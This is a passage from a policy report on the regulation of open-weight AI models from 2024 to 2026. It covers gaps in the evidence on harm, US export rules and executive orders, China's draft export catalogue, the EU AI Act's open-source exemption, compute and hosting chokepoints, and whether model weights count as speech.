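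Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly, so 3 million downloads of gpt-oss in a month could represent far fewer people. But one download can serve a whole company, and many people use open models through a website without downloading anything.

### What nobody has measured

No study has measured how much harm would have been avoided if a particular model's weights had stayed private. Suppose a group carried out 100 attacks in the year before it adopted an open-weight model and 200 in the year after. If it would otherwise have used a closed model and carried out 190, the release accounts for 10 attacks. If closed providers would have blocked it, limiting it to 110, the release accounts for 90. The evidence available to CrowdStrike or Bloomberg would be the same in both cases.

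A researcher could narrow the range by comparing counts of one kind of attack in the weeks before and after the release of a capable open model, during a period when the available closed models did not change. This would require consistent counts from many security companies, which have little reason to pool them, and a way to tell which model an attacker had used. Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, so the most private uses, both harmful and beneficial, are missing from every dataset.

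The evidence on benefits has the same gap. Nobody has counted the flaws that defenders fixed only because they had an open model. Hugging Face might have found a closed provider willing to help within a few hours, or the delay might have done it serious harm. Nagle and Yue estimated savings on price, but no comparable figure exists for research that would not have happened without open models.

Existing methods could answer some smaller questions. Nobody has published a laboratory trial that used 2026 models, or one that compared open-weight models with closed ones. Nor has anyone tested whether filtering the training data reduces what a determined beginner achieves in a laboratory, as distinct from a model's test scores.

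## Government rules on published model weights, 2024 to 2026

Governments began writing rules for published weights before anyone had measured how much harm or good they did. American officials considered controls several times between 2024 and 2026, but each time left published weights unrestricted. China's government, which had let its companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, proposed export licences for the most powerful of them in October 2026. The European Union exempts all but the most powerful open models from some of its requirements.

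### The advice to monitor

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to study "dual-use foundation models" with publicly available weights. The order used the term for large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

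The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and the internet, published its answer in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to gather evidence about the risks, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if they appeared, possibly by restricting future models. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA considered the marginal risk of open weights.

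NTIA's advice is sensible if closed models acquire dangerous abilities first, because officials can then watch those models and prepare. Epoch AI and the government institutes later found that open models lagged closed ones by several months, which suggests that closed models usually do come first. But monitoring cannot help with a model that people have already downloaded, so officials would have to recognise the warning signs and make a rule within those months. NTIA's plan also had no legal force, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish weights, but kept some of the monitoring by asking CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

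In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot be responsible for copies it does not control, and the governor vetoed the bill that September.

### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI technology. It dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

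The control did not cover published weights. The department could have overridden the publication exclusion, as it had done for encryption and for files for 3D-printing guns, but it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed their risks.

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open-weight one, since a foreign army would have no reason to steal a model if it could download a better one. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, although it was above the threshold. A company in any country could thus have exempted every weaker closed model by publishing a stronger one. Each release would have been reasonable on its own, but the rule set no limit on how far such releases could raise the effective threshold.

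The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best models on many tests. Outside estimates put the computing used to train it at a few per cent of the American threshold.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, calling it too bureaucratic. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Commerce Department formally revoked it as part of a new rule on chips, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese technology news report.

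### Washington in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI. It led to a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a review of cybersecurity risks. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone.

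The directive treated access to a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export, which is a contested reading of the law. Anthropic needed a licence even though it never gave customers the weights and could cut off their access within hours. If it had published the weights earlier, the plain wording of the publication exclusion would have put them outside the same regulations.

In July the administration turned its attention to Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on them, in retaliation for alleged distillation from closed American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, which also describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others was a response to these proposals.

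Bessent also warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this is a trade argument about unfairly cheap competition, and that customers who switch to a free model have decided that the better one is not worth its price. If a Chinese company copied the outputs of an American model, a ban on downloads would mostly burden American users who had copied nothing. If the concern is instead that the model could help attackers, a ban would not reach those abroad, and a criminal at home could get the file from a foreign website.

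On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the administration's review framework would not apply to open-weight models. It would concentrate on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, and the White House had not published the framework.

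The exemption for open-weight models is defensible while they trail closed ones, because reviewers would have seen the same abilities in a closed model months earlier. It also avoids a burden that would fall only on American developers, since DeepSeek could decline an American review. But published weights cannot be recalled, so a review before release is most valuable for the open-weight models that the White House planned to exempt. Officials can still test these models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then they can only warn people about them.

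An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the industry's campaign went too far. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says that ordinary use of open models, like that of closed ones, carries foreseeable risks, and that developers of both should have to reduce them to an acceptable level. A Just Security article opposing stricter rules argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the many governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford their own models towards Chinese ones. Another Just Security article points out that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. It recommends judging each model individually.

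Members of Congress have proposed giving officials more power:

- The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have stated explicitly that the Commerce Department may control exports of AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 3 in May 2024, but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended.
- In January 2025 Senator Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade with China in AI technology in both directions. Critics said that its ban on imports could make it a crime to download DeepSeek's models.
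- In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers could not deploy a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train unless they took part.

The Senate sent both of Hawley's bills to committee, where they remained at the end of 2025. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.

### China's draft catalogue

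Chinese officials began holding closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, both open and closed. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Webster (2026), who teaches at Stanford, suggested in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet stopped open releases because they had won Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill around the world and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Officials probably did not fear dissidents using the models, because the government already monitors the platforms on which people would have to organise. China also trailed the United States in AI by about six months, so its officials could expect Americans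 to face any new danger first. Webster expected curbs only when security risks that nobody could reduce outweighed these benefits.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The proposed bans include AI that writes malicious code able to evade detection and attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would face a licence requirement rather than a ban, presumably because defenders use it too.

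Licences would also be necessary for the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, the underlying source code, the architecture and the methods for training and running a model efficiently. A model would fall under the control if it met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared with the models then available:

- **Its training took at least 10^26 operations.** This is the same number that the United States had used in 2025. By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and the largest had taken about 2 × 10^25.
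- **It has at least two trillion parameters, another word for weights.** Four Chinese models had, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **It ranks among the world's top ten.** The ranking could concern overall performance, a specialised ability, the amount of use, safety or training efficiency. The draft names no organisation whose rankings would count.

The parameter count covers models that the operation count would miss. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and many build models that use only a small part of their weights for any one request. Such a model is large but takes fairly little computing power to train. However, a developer could avoid this condition by keeping its model just below two trillion parameters. The top-ten condition would be harder to plan around, because a company cannot know in advance how its model will rank.

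A developer would face different rules depending on how the model left the country. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers to reporters, give the following picture for a model that would need a licence:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
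|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or an online programming interface | Not controlled |
| The developer runs it on its own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Licence, granted automatically |
| The weights are already public | Not controlled |

Under the Chinese draft, as under American law, publishing weights to the whole world would be easier than delivering them to one foreign customer. American developers can usually post weights without telling officials, but the draft would require developers to file before posting a covered model, with approval normally following at once. Chinese officials would thus learn of a release while they could still stop it, and they could later make approval less automatic without writing a new law.

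The exclusion for public technology gave companies a reason to publish models quickly. ChinaTalk pointed out that a developer with a model above the thresholds could publish it before the catalogue became final, and the weights would then no longer be controlled.

### Registration and what followed the consultation

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the rule includes exports already under way. It covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and giving a foreigner control of its owner. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies must register licences to use model weights. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

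The rule on changes of ownership closes a gap that had worried the Chinese government. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar sales to need an export licence in future, wherever the company has moved.

It was less clear whether a company had to register before posting weights online, since it signs no contract with the people who download them. ChinaTalk noticed that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. An announcement on 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, supported that reading. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese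 developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Registration had therefore not delayed these two companies for long. However, the state had an interest in advertising quick registration, and these first cases are little evidence of how officials would treat a model with unusual hacking ability.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, afterwards defended the draft as routine, saying the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal, so at that date registration was binding but the licences, bans and automatic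 approvals were not.

### How Chinese developers changed their releases

Several companies altered their models within weeks of the draft. In November Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba presented the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

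The draft proposed banning exports of AI that can attack critical systems, and the timing suggests that it influenced these decisions. But companies had other reasons too. Zhipu's security review of GLM-5.3 came before the draft, although the closed-door talks had begun by then. Alibaba had withheld the weights of the best version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in the year, then published those of Qwen 3.8. Webster thought the earlier decision was probably commercial, because Alibaba earns money when customers use its models on its large cloud service.

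Ding and Anderson do not report tests of how much ability the companies removed. The method of removal matters as much as the amount, because users can usually undo a trained refusal more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never had. Either method will make it harder to measure how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, because a longer lag could mean that Chinese developers had fallen behind or that they had chosen to publish weaker models and keep stronger ones.

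### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

A model is exempt from the first two duties if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. The copyright policy and the summary of training data remain compulsory. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Llama 2's did. A model marketed as open source may therefore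 not be exempt.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, although the developer can argue against the presumption. Even if it publishes the weights, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

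The European threshold is a tenth of the one in the Chinese draft and the abandoned American rule. The largest Chinese models of October 2026 had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Chinese one. A Chinese company could therefore publish a model below its own government's draft threshold and still have to give the European Commission a full risk assessment.

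Some of these duties fit open weights badly. A developer cannot report incidents that it never hears about, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and websites that host it would probably comply, but the order would not affect copies people had already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues argue that existing rules are not equipped for such releases. A person who removes a model's safeguards usually does not take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

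The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules on open models are meant to prevent accidents and misuse in civilian life, and they do not apply to a European army that adapts an open-weight model for targeting.

### Where control can still act

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most plausible are the computing power used to train new models, the businesses that host published ones, and the hardware needed to run them.

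The United States has acted mainly on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses "SI" (superintelligence) to mean AI, reports that operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule may already be having an effect. Reuters, which VOA cites, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had missed its expected November release, and one source said the rule could delay it until 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its computing abroad.

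These are estimates from unnamed people, and the damage would vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese ones. The rule does not affect models that are already public. It may give defenders more time before somebody publishes a more dangerous model, but it slows Chinese work on models for hospitals as much as on models for the army.

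Limits on distillation would take effect sooner than limits on computing power but would have a smaller effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they affect the later stage of training, when developers refine an existing model, whereas computing power determines how capable the next large model can be. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has attributed the improvements in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design and denied that they came from distillation.

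Governments can also pressure hosting companies. Zhipu sells its models in the United States through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If Congress made Amazon liable for hosting Chinese models, most American businesses would probably stop using them, because few want to run their own servers. Criminals who already had the weights would be largely unaffected, so the measure would help Zhipu's American competitors more than it would help victims of hacking.

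Hardware is a more promising chokepoint for the very largest models. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a user would need about 15 of them just to load the model. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Most individuals would have to rent that equipment, and the rental company can ask who they are. States and well-funded criminal groups can buy their own, and others can use smaller models or compressed versions of the large ones.

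### Are weights speech?

If an American government restricted the publication of weights, somebody would probably sue, and the court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment covers them. No American court is known to have ruled on this. The encryption rulings in *Bernstein* (later withdrawn) and *Junger* protected source code because programmers read it, but almost nobody can read weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is therefore no general constitutional right to distribute them.

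The Third Circuit's test for printable gun files partly supports his position because it denies protection to purely functional code, but it also requires judges to consider who is communicating with whom and why. A researcher who publishes a small model alongside a paper, so that colleagues can examine how it stores facts, is using the weights much as Bernstein used his four pages of code. A company that posts a model with two trillion weights for customers to install would have a weaker case. It could point to researchers who study the file, but most people who download it want to run it.

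Another argument is that restricting model weights can burden speech even if the weights are not speech themselves, because people use language models to write. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. This argument is weaker against a rule that covers only a few very capable models, since people could still write with thousands of others.

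Even if the First Amendment covers weights, the government might win. Under *Junger* it would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it directly and materially. Evidence that a model helps beginners make a virus would go a long way towards showing real harm. Showing that the rule would reduce that harm is difficult when people can download a Chinese model instead, unless the American model is clearly stronger. A ban on publishing the world's most capable model would therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on the tenth most capable, and the security argument for it is also stronger.

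A ban on downloading Chinese models would raise a different question, because it would restrict what Americans may receive. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Sanctions law similarly exempts informational materials, which probably include source code. Weights are a less certain case. If Bessent's Treasury Department sanctioned a Chinese developer, its lawyers would have to decide whether a file that Americans download mainly to run is information.
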